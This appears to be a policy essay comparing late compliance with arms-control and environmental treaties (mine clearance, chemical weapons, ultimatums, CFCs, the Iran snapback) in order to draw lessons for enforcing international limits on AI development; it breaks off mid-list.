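The first mine-clearance deadlines fell in 2009, and 15 states asked for extensions the year before. Members granted all of them. They also approved all four requests made in 2012 and all five made in 2015, according to Landmine Monitor (2013) and Landmine Monitor (2016). Seven states asked for extensions in 2013, two in 2016 and fourteen in 2025. States made 47 requests in those six years, and more in the years between.

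Many states ask for extensions repeatedly. Most of the fourteen that asked in 2025 had already received at least one, including Angola, Argentina, Ethiopia, Senegal, Türkiye and Zimbabwe. Cambodia joined the treaty in 2000 and should have finished clearing its mines in 2010. It obtained extensions to 2019, 2025 and now the end of 2030, citing a lack of resources and the discovery of more mined land (The Star, *Cambodian mine clearance target extended to 2030 amid ongoing border challenges*, 2025). Members had set a common goal of finishing everywhere by 2025, but one of Landmine Monitor's researchers told UN News (2025) that 2030 seems to be the new target.

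The count includes some states that could hardly have done better. Argentina's latest extension, to March 2029, concerns islands that it claims but Britain controls, and Britain maintains that no mines are left there. Burkina Faso had reported no mined land when it joined, then found new improvised mines. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) records that members extended Burkina Faso's deadline to the end of 2028 and approved of its asking for only the time it needed to survey the problem.

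On paper, a state that wants an extension must say how long it needs and why, what money and equipment it has, and how the delay will affect people living near the mines. It should also supply a costed plan for several years of survey and clearance. A committee of four member states studies the request, consults mine-clearing organisations and questions the government before the annual meeting decides.

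Extensions come with conditions. In December 2025, Angola received five more years, to the end of 2030, to clear its mined land. It is to report by 30 April each year on the land it has cleared, the area that remains and the money it has raised, and to submit a new work plan by April 2028. Members phrased these conditions gently, as things from which "the Convention would benefit".

States do not always meet the conditions on extensions. Six states were due to submit updated work plans in 2025 under earlier extensions, but only Bosnia and Herzegovina and Ukraine had done so by the time the Committee on Article 5 Implementation sent members its *Activities and Priorities for Implementation* (2025). Tajikistan sent its request for an extension in October, more than six months late. Senegal sent its request even later, and the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's members noted that it had "acted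 prudently" by explaining why. The committee complained that late submissions left members less able to make informed decisions, but it could not impose a penalty.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) criticizes this leniency. In *Clear mines*, it points out that extensions were meant for exceptional cases such as war or very heavy contamination. It believes that several states would not have needed one if they had started earlier or worked more efficiently. In June 2025 the ICBL blamed slow clearance partly on "a permissive extension process that undermines accountability" and asked members to grant only as much time as a state's costed plan covers. That would be a sensible rule for AI too, because a developer would have to show what it would do with each month it asked for.

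### Inability, priorities and self-interest

These cases give some support to both explanations of non-compliance, the management view of Chayes and Chayes and the enforcement view of Downs and colleagues. Russia in the 1990s fits the management view well. It lacked money and plants, other governments supplied some of both, and it finished without any threat of punishment. Cambodia and Angola fit this view too, because they have more mined land than they can afford to clear quickly.

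The United States is harder to explain this way. It was a rich country with a clear duty that inspectors could check, and it missed the deadline by eleven years. It might well have finished by 2012 if it had burned the weapons in Kentucky and Colorado as it burned the rest. Congress decided that the residents' objections to burning mattered more. It first made that choice before the treaty was in force and did not reverse it as the deadline approached. A heavy penalty might have changed that decision, but it could also have led the army to override people with reasonable fears about what it would release into their air.

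Still, the United States did finish destroying its stock, and nobody forced it to. Downs and colleagues expect demanding agreements to need strong penalties, but they would call this one shallow for the United States, meaning that it demanded little. Congress had ordered the stock destroyed twelve years before the convention took effect, and the old weapons were leaking, costly to guard and of little use to an army that had better ones. On this view, US compliance is weak evidence of how a state would treat a duty to give up something it wanted to keep.

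Mine clearance likewise benefits the country that does it, by saving its citizens from injury and letting its farmers return to their fields. If extensions are almost certain and there is no penalty for lateness, the model of a company facing a deadline predicts that nobody will prepare. Yet more than half of the affected treaty members reduced their contamination in 2024, because they gain from clearance regardless of the deadline. An AI developer that stops a training run bears all of the lost revenue but gets much less of the benefit, because it shares any gain in safety with the whole world.

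Some members of the Mine Ban Treaty have recently abandoned its limits when they thought they needed mines for defence. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all withdrawn since 2025 because they fear Russia. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine, which is at war, declared that it had suspended the treaty. The treaty does not allow this, and Ukraine has since made and used new mines in violation of it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026).

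That leaves 162 members, a large majority of the world's states, and three countries joined during the same period. But the five that left had stayed in for years while they felt safe, and they left because they wanted mines again. Longer deadlines or more technical help with clearing land would not have kept them. A government that came to see advanced AI as necessary for its defence would probably behave the same way.

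### Late parties and hidden stocks

In 2012 the United States was years behind schedule in destroying its chemical weapons, but every member of the treaty could find out how many tons were left and where they were. The delay was inconvenient and breached the treaty, but it did not take any country's military by surprise. A state that hides weapons, by contrast, may meet every deadline on paper, because inspectors measure progress against the state's baseline declaration. "100 per cent destroyed" means that the state has destroyed everything it chose to declare.

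Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, declared its stockpile and began destroying it under inspection. After Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011, the new authorities declared further chemical weapons that his government had concealed. Until then, the published percentages had overstated Libya's progress because they covered only the declared stockpile. Syria, which joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, also left weapons out of its declaration.

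Russia was late in destroying its declared chemical weapons and may also have concealed a separate programme. It finished destroying the 40,000 tons it had declared in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a nerve agent from a family developed by Soviet chemists. Britain and its allies blamed the Russian government, which denied responsibility. If the accusation is correct, inspectors spent two decades accurately measuring the destruction of Russia's old arsenal without monitoring a much smaller, more modern programme.

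A regulator enforcing a postponed AI limit should not treat a missed deadline as its main sign of bad faith. A laboratory that reports that a fifth of its chips are not yet at a monitored site has at least declared those chips, while one that submits its list on time may have left out a cluster. The regulator should require plans, reports and visits from late parties, as the OPCW did. These measures will not reveal chips that a party never declared, so inspectors also need other sources, such as sales records or intelligence.

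### How far the comparison goes

Delay was tolerable under the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because the treaty deferred only the destruction of old weapons. It banned production and use from the first day, so a late party still grew weaker each year as its stock shrank. The share of Russia's stockpile still to be destroyed fell from 51 to 40 per cent in 2011 alone, and further delay would not have given Russia a better weapon.

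If a party's duty to stop training is deferred along with its other duties, it may grow stronger while it is late in obeying an AI limit. Suppose a developer doubles the compute in its largest training run every year. After a five-year extension like the one in the convention, its largest run would use 32 times as much compute as at the start. After an eleven-year overrun like the American one, it would use about 2,000 times as much, an increase that other states could not treat as a mere nuisance.

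The chemical weapons precedent fits better when a limit stops training immediately and delays only the handling of hardware. The If Anyone Builds It draft does this, allowing 120 days to register and move chips. Delay is still more dangerous with chips than with mustard shells. Chips are worth a lot of money, which gives their owners a strong reason to keep them, and a developer could use them for a forbidden training run without leaving victims or residue for inspectors to find. Inspectors would need to watch the chips during the delay as well as count them at the end.

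Arms control and AI also differ in the pace of decisions. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty ask states to submit extension requests at least nine months before the meeting that decides on them, to allow time to study each request. Wiblin thinks a limit on recursive self-improvement has to be in place within nine months. If he is right, an AI regulator that borrowed the treaty's procedure would not decide its first request until that period was over.

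## When do ultimatums work?

Most states that missed deadlines for destroying chemical weapons or clearing mines had accepted those duties voluntarily, but Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons in 2013 only after the United States threatened to bomb it. Governments that wanted a reluctant state to accept an AI limit might also set a deadline and threaten punishment. Over the past century, states that received such demands complied a little less than half the time, and some obeyed the visible part of a demand while secretly violating the rest.

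### How often threats succeed

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) counts 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, such as who held a piece of land or whether weapons inspectors could enter, and threatened military force if it refused. It includes threats with or without a deadline, but excludes threats between countries already at war, threats against rebels and terrorist groups, and warnings not to do something the target had not yet done.

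Sechser counted a threat as a success only if the target voluntarily did the main part of what the threatening state had demanded. Partial concessions counted as failures, and so did demands that the threatening state had to impose by force. The American threat against Iraq in 1990 therefore counts as a failure, although a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait the next year. By this standard, 87 of the 210 threats (41 per cent) succeeded.

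Few of these threats had an explicit deadline, because leaders like to keep their options open in a crisis. Sweijs (2023), in *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, studied only threats with one. He collected 87 ultimatums from 1920 to 2020, and the target complied in almost half of them, according to HCSS, the Dutch research institute where he works. This is slightly higher than Sechser's figure, but the two sets of cases differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to deadlines.

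Sweijs divides ultimatums into four types, which differ mainly in what the issuer wants and is prepared to do:

- In a dictate, a much stronger state announces terms that it could impose anyway.
- A conditional war declaration commits the issuer to fight unless the target accepts.
- A bluff threatens something the issuer does not intend to do.
- A brinkmanship ultimatum pushes both sides towards a disaster in the hope that the target will back away first.

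He included the Spanish government's 2017 ultimatums to Catalonia's separatist government in the last group, because Madrid was the stronger side and was trying to get its way without large-scale violence.

In the cases Sweijs studied, many targets complied with ultimatums, and issuers achieved their demands in most of the cases that escalated. He therefore rejects the view, often held by diplomats and scholars, that ultimatums are too risky because a public deadline can humiliate the target and leaves the issuer to choose between carrying out the threat and losing face. In 2017, when he had 86 cases, he told a Dutch newspaper that about half of the targets had refused at first but issuers had eventually got their way nine times out of ten (HCSS republished the interview). He thought it crucial that the issuer be able and willing to carry out its threat.

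By his figures, issuers of ultimatums often get what they want, but ultimatums are not necessarily safe, because an issuer that gets its way after a refusal has usually had to use force or other coercion. Even force does not always work. The Netherlands issued several ultimatums to Indonesian nationalists in the 1940s and followed them with military campaigns, but foreign governments sided with the Indonesians and the Dutch lost their colony. For an AI limit, the rate of compliance before any escalation is the more useful figure, since an ultimatum would be meant to stop a dangerous project without a war.

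### Why the strong fail more often

One would expect powerful states to make the most effective threats. Sechser found the reverse, as the table shows.

| Sechser's cases | Threats | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger spent less, or no more | 47 | 60% |
| Challenger had nuclear weapons and the target did not | 33 | 18% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
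| Challenger mobilised troops or made another show of force | 162 | 50% |
| No show of force | 48 | 13% |

These simple comparisons do not adjust for other differences between the cases, and governments do not make threats at random. Suppose a powerful state has 100 disputes with weaker neighbours. In 60 of them, the neighbour gives way after a quiet hint, so no threat is recorded. The state threatens the other 40 neighbours, which are unusually stubborn, and 14 comply. Its recorded success rate is 35 per cent, although it got its way in 74 of the 100 disputes. A weak state with 100 disputes might dare to threaten only the ten neighbours it is most confident will comply. If six of them do, its recorded rate is 60 per cent, but it got its way in only six disputes.

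This is a selection effect, a pattern that arises from how cases enter the data. It could also exaggerate the value of a show of force, since a government that cares enough to move troops was probably already more likely to follow through. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, apply similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. They expect a nuclear advantage to affect the result mainly when leaders did not account for it beforehand, because a government considers its opponent's known arsenal when deciding whether to start a crisis. They find that nuclear threats of this kind succeed about 30 per cent of the time.

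The 41 per cent figure is therefore not the chance that an AI ultimatum would work. A government would probably issue one only after private talks, offers of money and export controls had failed, and the state receiving it would badly want to continue development.

George and Simons, in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, give another reason powerful states' ultimatums fail. The weaker state may have more at stake and refuse to back down. It may also fear that the powerful state will demand more next time, or attack it anyway.

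### Assurances

A threat gives the target a reason to comply only if complying makes punishment less likely. Suppose a government would lose 30 units by giving in and 100 units if punished. It expects punishment with a probability of 0.8 if it refuses and 0.1 if it complies. Its expected loss is 80 if it refuses and 30 + 10 = 40 if it complies, so it complies. If it comes to believe the probability of punishment after complying is 0.7, its expected loss from complying rises to 30 + 70 = 100, so it refuses.

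A stronger threat would barely help in the second case. Even if punishment for refusing became certain, the government would lose 100 whether it refused or complied, so it would have no reason to prefer compliance. In general, let V be the value of what the target would give up, P the loss from the punishment, and r and c the probabilities of punishment after refusal and after compliance. The target gives in only if V is less than (r − c)P, which threats increase by raising r and assurances increase by lowering c.

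Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes it easier for a state both to carry out its threat and to return with another demand. A strong state therefore needs a reputation for restraint, which it earns by leaving states alone once they have complied. They think this helps to explain why the United States so often fails to coerce much weaker countries, and cite an earlier review of 15 prominent American attempts that found no complete success.

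In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues tested the argument in an online survey of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatened to pressure American forces in the region if it refused. The researchers varied two details at random. Half of respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and half that the United States did. Some read that China had kept an earlier agreement to divide another group of islands with Vietnam, and others that it had later demanded more from Vietnam.

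Respondents then took the role of a policy adviser and said how the United States should respond, on a four-point scale from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. They also rated how likely China was to cause trouble if the United States refused and if it gave in, each on a five-point scale.

Chinese superiority made the threat more believable by about 0.4 points and the assurance less believable by about 0.2. A record of restraint towards Vietnam made the assurance more believable by about 0.35 points, had no clear effect on the threat, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. A state can apparently make its promises more believable without making its threats less so.

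Cebul and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so selection effects cannot explain these results. But the experiment did not reproduce the poor record of strong states. Respondents were on balance less willing to resist a more powerful China, because the stronger threat outweighed the weaker assurance. Cebul and colleagues suggest that the weaker assurance could outweigh the stronger threat when a threat is already highly credible and more power adds little to it. That may be right, but selection could also explain much of the pattern in Sechser's data. The respondents were also ordinary citizens judging a dispute over small islands. A government deciding whether to surrender a major weapon would have more to fear from a broken promise.

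Assurances seemed to help persuade Muammar Gaddafi to dismantle Libya's nuclear programme in 2003. He had repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States and its allies intervened against him in Libya's civil war, and rebels killed him. Cebul and colleagues note that the intervention arguably broke those assurances. Governments that receive similar promises now have a reason to doubt them.

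### Germany, 1920–21

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and set a deadline of 31 March 1920. The Allies moved the date to July. That month, at a conference in Spa, Belgium, German ministers asked for more time because they wanted troops to put down unrest at home. The Allies agreed to a limit of 150,000 men by 1 October and 100,000 by 1 January 1921.

This extension came with an ultimatum. In return for the extra months, Germany had to disarm its civilian militias, collect weapons from the public and abolish conscription. If it failed, the Allies would occupy more of its territory, possibly including the Ruhr, its main industrial region. Germany cut its official army to about 100,000 men by the new deadline, but the state of Bavaria refused to disband its militia, which had some 300,000 members.

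On 5 May 1921, in London, the Allies gave Germany six days to agree to pay 132 billion gold marks in reparations, finish its overdue disarmament and try accused war criminals. Otherwise they would occupy the Ruhr. Germans had reason to believe the threat, because Allied troops had moved into Düsseldorf and two nearby towns in March. The German cabinet had just resigned over the crisis, but a new one under Joseph Wirth accepted the terms in time. Germany paid the first billion marks that summer, and the Bavarian militia dissolved.

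Germany accepted the London ultimatum in a single vote in May 1921, but paying the reparations bill would have taken decades. The ultimatum still looked like a success that autumn. Germany soon fell behind on its payments, and France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923. Sechser's data contain several separate threats over German reparations, because Britain and France made a new one with each new set of demands. A researcher who counted only the acceptance in May 1921 would miss the default that followed.

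The army was meanwhile evading the limits. It kept a general staff under another name, though the treaty forbade one, and trained illegal reserves that became known as the Black Reichswehr. From the mid-1920s it tested aircraft, tanks and poison gas in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go. In Germany, the inspectors oversaw the destruction of huge quantities of guns and ammunition, and they reported many violations before they left in 1927. By then the Allied governments, especially Britain's, had little desire for another occupation.

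The threat worked best on things the Allies could count, such as soldiers on the payroll and gold marks. It did little to stop officers from planning and training for a larger army. When Hitler openly abandoned the treaty's limits in 1935, Germany had the expertise to rearm quickly. Similarly, an AI developer could hand over its chips on time but still work on better algorithms or rent computing capacity in a country that had not signed the agreement.

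### Iraq, 1991–2003

In April 1991, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and any missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Inspectors would then supervise their destruction, and the ban on Iraqi oil exports would stay in place until the work was complete. Iraq, which had just lost the Gulf War, accepted within days.

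Iraq's declaration listed some chemical weapons and missiles, left out others and denied that the country had biological weapons. In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden. It kept poor records and had no inspectors present, so it lost the best evidence that it was disarming. It did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Inspectors then had good reason to doubt Iraq when it told them, truthfully, that it had nothing left. They withdrew in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

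Resolution 1441, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in November 2002, offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and warned of "serious consequences" if it did not. Iraq had seven days to accept and 30 days to submit a complete declaration. It accepted on time, let the inspectors return and handed over about 12,000 pages, much of it old. The inspectors found no stockpiles, but they could not establish what had happened to chemicals and biological agents Iraq had once possessed, and they asked for more time. In early March 2003 Iraq began to destroy a class of missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

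On 17 March 2003, President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq, and the invasion began three days later. George and Simons rank a change of government as the most ambitious demand a coercing state can make, above stopping an action or undoing one. Saddam Hussein could not have kept power by complying, because the ultimatum required him to give it up.

In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States had sent to search for the weapons, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had no active nuclear programme. Soldiers found chemical shells from before the Gulf War, but nobody found the arsenal Bush had described. The group also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to restart some programmes once sanctions ended.

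By 2002 Iraq had met the most important demand, but it was punished anyway. In the formula, c was close to r. This was partly because others could not see that Iraq had complied. A state that has destroyed its weapons and one that has hidden them well will both tell inspectors they have nothing to declare. If the issuer cannot tell them apart, it will punish both or neither, so the state that complied is treated no better.

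The other reason was political. A 1998 US law made it official policy to support removing Saddam Hussein from power. Cebul and colleagues quote his minister Tariq Aziz, who complained to inspectors in the 1990s that Iraq could meet 70 per cent of their demands and still have no guarantee against another attack. They also cite political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote in 2003 that the Bush administration had undercut its own threats by refusing to promise that Saddam could stay in power if he disarmed.

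Better assurances might not have been enough. Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to think that he might still have dangerous weapons, so he had a reason not to be completely open. There is also some evidence that he expected other powers to hold the United States back. If so, he underestimated the threat as well as distrusting the promise. And if Bush intended to invade regardless of what Iraq did, as some scholars argue, no answer from Baghdad would have prevented the war.

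### Syria, 2013–14

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. President Barack Obama blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. Syria's ally Russia then negotiated an alternative with the United States. Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention, list its chemical weapons within a week and give up all of them by the middle of 2014. Syria therefore had about nine months, during a civil war, to do work that had taken other countries many years.

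The OPCW's interim deadlines required Syria to disable its production equipment by 1 November 2013, ship its most dangerous chemicals out of the country by 31 December and nearly all the rest by 5 February 2014. Syria met the first deadline and missed the other two. The first shipment did not leave until 7 January, and at the end of that month American officials said only about 4 per cent of the most important chemicals had gone. The Syrian government blamed fighting along the roads to the port and asked for more protective equipment, but the Americans replied that it already had what it needed.

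Syria then agreed to a new date of 27 April. By then it had removed about 92 per cent of its declared chemicals, and the last of the roughly 1,300 tonnes left on 23 June. An American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea. Nobody carried out the threat of force when Syria missed the interim dates. But each missed shipment was visible within days, so other governments could press for the next shipment long before the final deadline.

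Fear of air strikes cannot be the whole explanation. The British parliament had voted against taking part, and Obama was struggling to win support in Congress. The Security Council had endorsed the schedule, but it would have needed to pass another resolution to authorise any punishment, and Russia could have vetoed it. But Russia had helped negotiate the schedule, and Syria depended on Russian support in the civil war.

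The deal also gave President Bashar al-Assad an unusually strong assurance. The United States dropped its plans for air strikes, and the deal did not require him to resign. During the removal, foreign governments needed his officials and soldiers to get the chemicals safely to the port. Saddam Hussein had no offer this good in 2003. Assad gave up a weapon he could manage without and kept his government, his other weapons and his ally.

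He also kept some of his chemical weapons capability. From 2014, OPCW specialists found gaps in Syria's declaration, and Syria amended it repeatedly without resolving them. Syrian forces used chlorine as a weapon, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible for the sarin attack, but Syria and Russia denied it.

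Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. In 2025 the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in chemical weapons work, while Assad's government had declared fewer than 30. Some of those suspicions may turn out to be wrong, but it took a change of government for outsiders to learn how much they had missed, eleven years after the removal of Syria's chemical weapons had apparently ended.

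The ultimatum was still worth issuing. It led to the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a war zone where the government could have used them and the Islamic State might have captured them. Partial success is valuable with sarin because each tonne removed can no longer kill anyone. Partial success does not have this value for a ban on superintelligence, which a single violation could defeat.

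### Demands to stop AI development

These cases concern threats between governments. Sechser excluded demands on non-state organisations, so his figures don't show how a laboratory would respond to its own government. The repeatedly extended deadline for the sale of TikTok is a closer parallel. An ultimatum about AI would resemble the historical ones if a state or coalition told another state to halt a large training run or open its data centres, and threatened sanctions, sabotage or military force.

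The success of an ultimatum would depend heavily on whether the issuer could see compliance. A trained model is much harder to track than a large data centre because it is a set of files that someone can copy onto a few storage drives. A government that ordered a laboratory to delete a model would have no simple way to prove that every copy was gone. Like Iraq, it could comply fully and have little evidence to show for it.

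An ultimatum should tell the target how to prove that it has complied and forbid it to destroy anything before inspectors arrive. Otherwise, a nervous laboratory might wipe its servers and scrap its chips as soon as it received the demand. That would look like cooperation, but it would erase the training logs and purchase records that inspectors need for a baseline declaration.

Demands about AI also differ in how easily the target can reverse its compliance. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a laboratory that paused a run could resume it within hours. A dismantled data centre would take much longer to rebuild. George and Simons observe that more ambitious demands are harder to enforce, and the least ambitious demand on their scale is to stop doing something. A pause is therefore the demand a state would most readily accept, but also the one it could most easily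 abandon. An issuer might reasonably begin with a pause, but it would have to monitor compliance and maintain its threat for as long as the pause lasted, which the Allies could not do in Germany for even ten years.

One advantage of easy reversal is that a government may be more willing to pause if it knows it can resume when the other side breaks its promise. Believing a false assurance would then do less harm. By contrast, Syria could not get its sarin ingredients back from the American ship, and Gaddafi could not quickly rebuild his nuclear programme in 2011.

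The hardest problem arises if the issuer keeps developing AI. Suppose two states have equal capabilities, and one forces the other to stop but continues to train larger models. Each year, the state that stopped will be less able to refuse further demands. The issuer might sincerely promise not to exploit its growing advantage, but it could not bind its successors. In the formula, c rises with every year of compliance.

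Cebul and colleagues expect assurances to matter most when future disputes are likely to resemble the present one, because a target that gives way once reveals that it might do so again. Disputes over AI limits are likely to recur because regulators have to keep lowering the training threshold as methods improve. A state that accepted a ceiling of 10^26 operations under threat would expect a demand for 10^25 next. It could not easily tell whether the issuer was responding to better algorithms or taking advantage of the state's weakness.

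The Treaty of Versailles had a similar flaw. The victors described German disarmament as a first step towards limiting the arms of all nations, but they never agreed on general limits for armies and air forces. German governments of every kind used that failure to argue that the restrictions on Germany were unjust. Many people in Britain came to agree, which weakened support there for enforcement.

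An issuer could avoid much of this by obeying the limit itself, under the same inspections and on the same dates. It would give up the lead that makes its promises hard to believe, and any later cut in the threshold would restrict it as much as the target. A government that considered its own AI programme essential to its security would find this very hard to accept. But if it refused, it would be asking its rival to make a sacrifice it would not make itself, and the rival could reasonably conclude that the demand was about winning the race.

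## What brings a late party into compliance?

Conditional payments helped get Russia to close its last factories making ozone-destroying chemicals in December 2000, five years late. The automatic penalty in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal took effect on schedule in September 2025, but more than a year later inspectors still cannot enter the sites that worry them most. Russia was short of money and had little to gain from continuing to make the chemicals, whereas Iran valued what other governments wanted it to give up, and two of those governments had bombed it shortly before the penalty took effect.

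### The ozone treaty's grace period

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 mainly restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Governments later tightened it several times. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year received a grace period of about ten years. The table gives the final timetable for the main CFCs.

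| Step | Industrialised countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–97 |
| Freeze at the baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| First large cut | 75% by January 1994 | 50% by January 2005 |
| Second large cut | none | 85% by January 2007 |
| End of use, with small exemptions | January 1996 | January 2010 |

Industrialised countries could not raise their baseline because 1986 was already over when they signed, but the developing countries' baseline years were still almost a decade away. Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes of CFCs a year but raised this to 1,500 tonnes from 1995 to 1997. It could then use 1,500 tonnes under the freeze, and 750 tonnes instead of 500 after the 50 per cent cut. The treaty limited this by capping the baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person. An AI limit set as a share of each developer's average compute over the next two years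 would create the same incentive to raise the baseline, whereas an average over the past two years would not.

### Payments and trade limits

In 1990 the treaty's members set up the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

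The fund pays for large projects in instalments. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million to end CFC production by 2010, and auditors checked each year's output before the fund released the next payment. China's production had peaked at about 55,000 tonnes in 1998, and in July 2007 the country closed five of its last six plants, two and a half years early.

The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. They also agreed to stop importing non-members' refrigerators, air conditioners and some other products that contained CFCs. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits. South Korea, which exported many cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. By September 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

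Members of the Montreal Protocol that fell behind had to explain themselves to a committee of ten governments, which usually agreed a plan with them that set yearly targets. From the early 2000s, when the members made decisions about developing countries that were behind, they typically offered more help but also warned that exporters might stop supplying the chemical if the country missed its new targets. Cutting off supply would have directly enforced the limit on a country that imported all its CFCs.

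The effect of the payments is hard to separate from that of the trade limits, because most developing countries were subject to both. Substitutes also became cheaper over the same years, which would have made compliance easier without either.

The trade limits carry over to AI better than the payments do. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, and chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that lost its supply would fall behind. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, members would by default refuse any sale of AI chips to a non-member. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would also offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

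Paying AI developers to comply would be much harder. The Multilateral Fund paid the extra cost when a refrigerator factory switched to a different chemical, but a laboratory that gives up training larger models has no substitute to buy. One large AI data centre can also cost more than the fund has spent in its history.

### Russia's missed deadline

In May 1995 Russia and four other former communist countries warned that they might not be able to end CFC use by January 1996, and asked for more time. Russia counted as an industrialised country under the Montreal Protocol, so it could not draw on the treaty's Multilateral Fund.

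The other members kept the original deadline. In December 1995 they declared that Russia would be in breach from January and recommended international help, provided that Russia supplied data and a plan. They also tried to limit the damage by letting Russia export CFCs only to other former Soviet states, which could not resell them. They adopted this restriction over Russia's objection. Their response was firmer than the 2011 chemical weapons decision, which avoided calling Russia and the United States non-compliant and imposed no trade limits.

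The Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, gave about $60 million to help Russian companies stop using CFCs, but the factories that made the chemicals kept running. After legal supplies ended in the United States and western Europe, prices rose and smugglers brought in CFCs from Russia and elsewhere. In 1998 ten governments and the World Bank arranged separate payments to close the factories, and the last production stopped in December 2000.

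Help moved Russia toward compliance, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, though it came with conditions and a trade restriction. Russia's CFC production had also shrunk along with its economy, so foreign governments were paying it to give up a declining business, whereas a leading AI laboratory would be giving up a growing one. The smuggling is also relevant to AI, because a developer that is allowed extra time could sell computing capacity to customers whose own deadline has passed. A regulator that grants an extension should specify who may use the developer's chips in the meantime.

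### Illegal CFC-11 in China

China had apparently finished phasing out CFCs by 2018. That year, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that global emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had risen after 2012 by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using the gas, which was cheaper than the legal alternative.

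In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They compared readings from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how the wind carries the gas. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. Production was probably even greater, because foam holds much of the gas for years.

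Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and shut down illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level. The treaty's members never formally declared China in breach, so exposure seems to have been enough. But the Chinese government had already banned the gas, and nobody showed that it had approved the production. Exposure might have much less effect on a government that had ordered the violation.

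Scientists reported the rise about five years after it began. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but a ban on superintelligence might not. A secret training run would also leave no trace in the air.

### How the snapback works

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear work and the United Nations lifted its sanctions. The Security Council wrote the snapback into Resolution 2231, which it adopted unanimously, as the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) records. The procedure had four steps:

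1. A participant in the deal told the council that another participant was in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
2. If no member proposed a resolution to continue sanctions relief within ten days, the council's president had to propose one.
3. The council had to vote within 30 days of the complaint. As usual, the resolution needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.
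4. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically.

New UN sanctions normally need nine votes in the Security Council, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran. Under the snapback, the council voted instead on whether to continue Iran's sanctions relief. Britain, France or the United States could veto the continuation, and Russia and China could not then stop the sanctions from returning.

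The snapback rule in the Iran nuclear deal had two weaknesses. First, it restored all of the sanctions at once, so it was too severe for small breaches. Britain, France and Germany said in a statement on the website of the German Mission to the UN that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019, but they did not use the snapback until 2025. Second, it could penalise Iran but not the United States, which left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran lost much of its reward despite complying, which gave it reason to doubt the next promise.

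### The extension offered in 2025

The three European governments could trigger the snapback penalty only until it expired in October 2025. In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In August, the three governments wrote that they would trigger the snapback unless Iran reached a diplomatic solution or accepted an extension by the end of the month, according to The National (2025).

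The offer was a conditional extension of up to six months. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists what Iran had to do in return:

- resume negotiations with the United States
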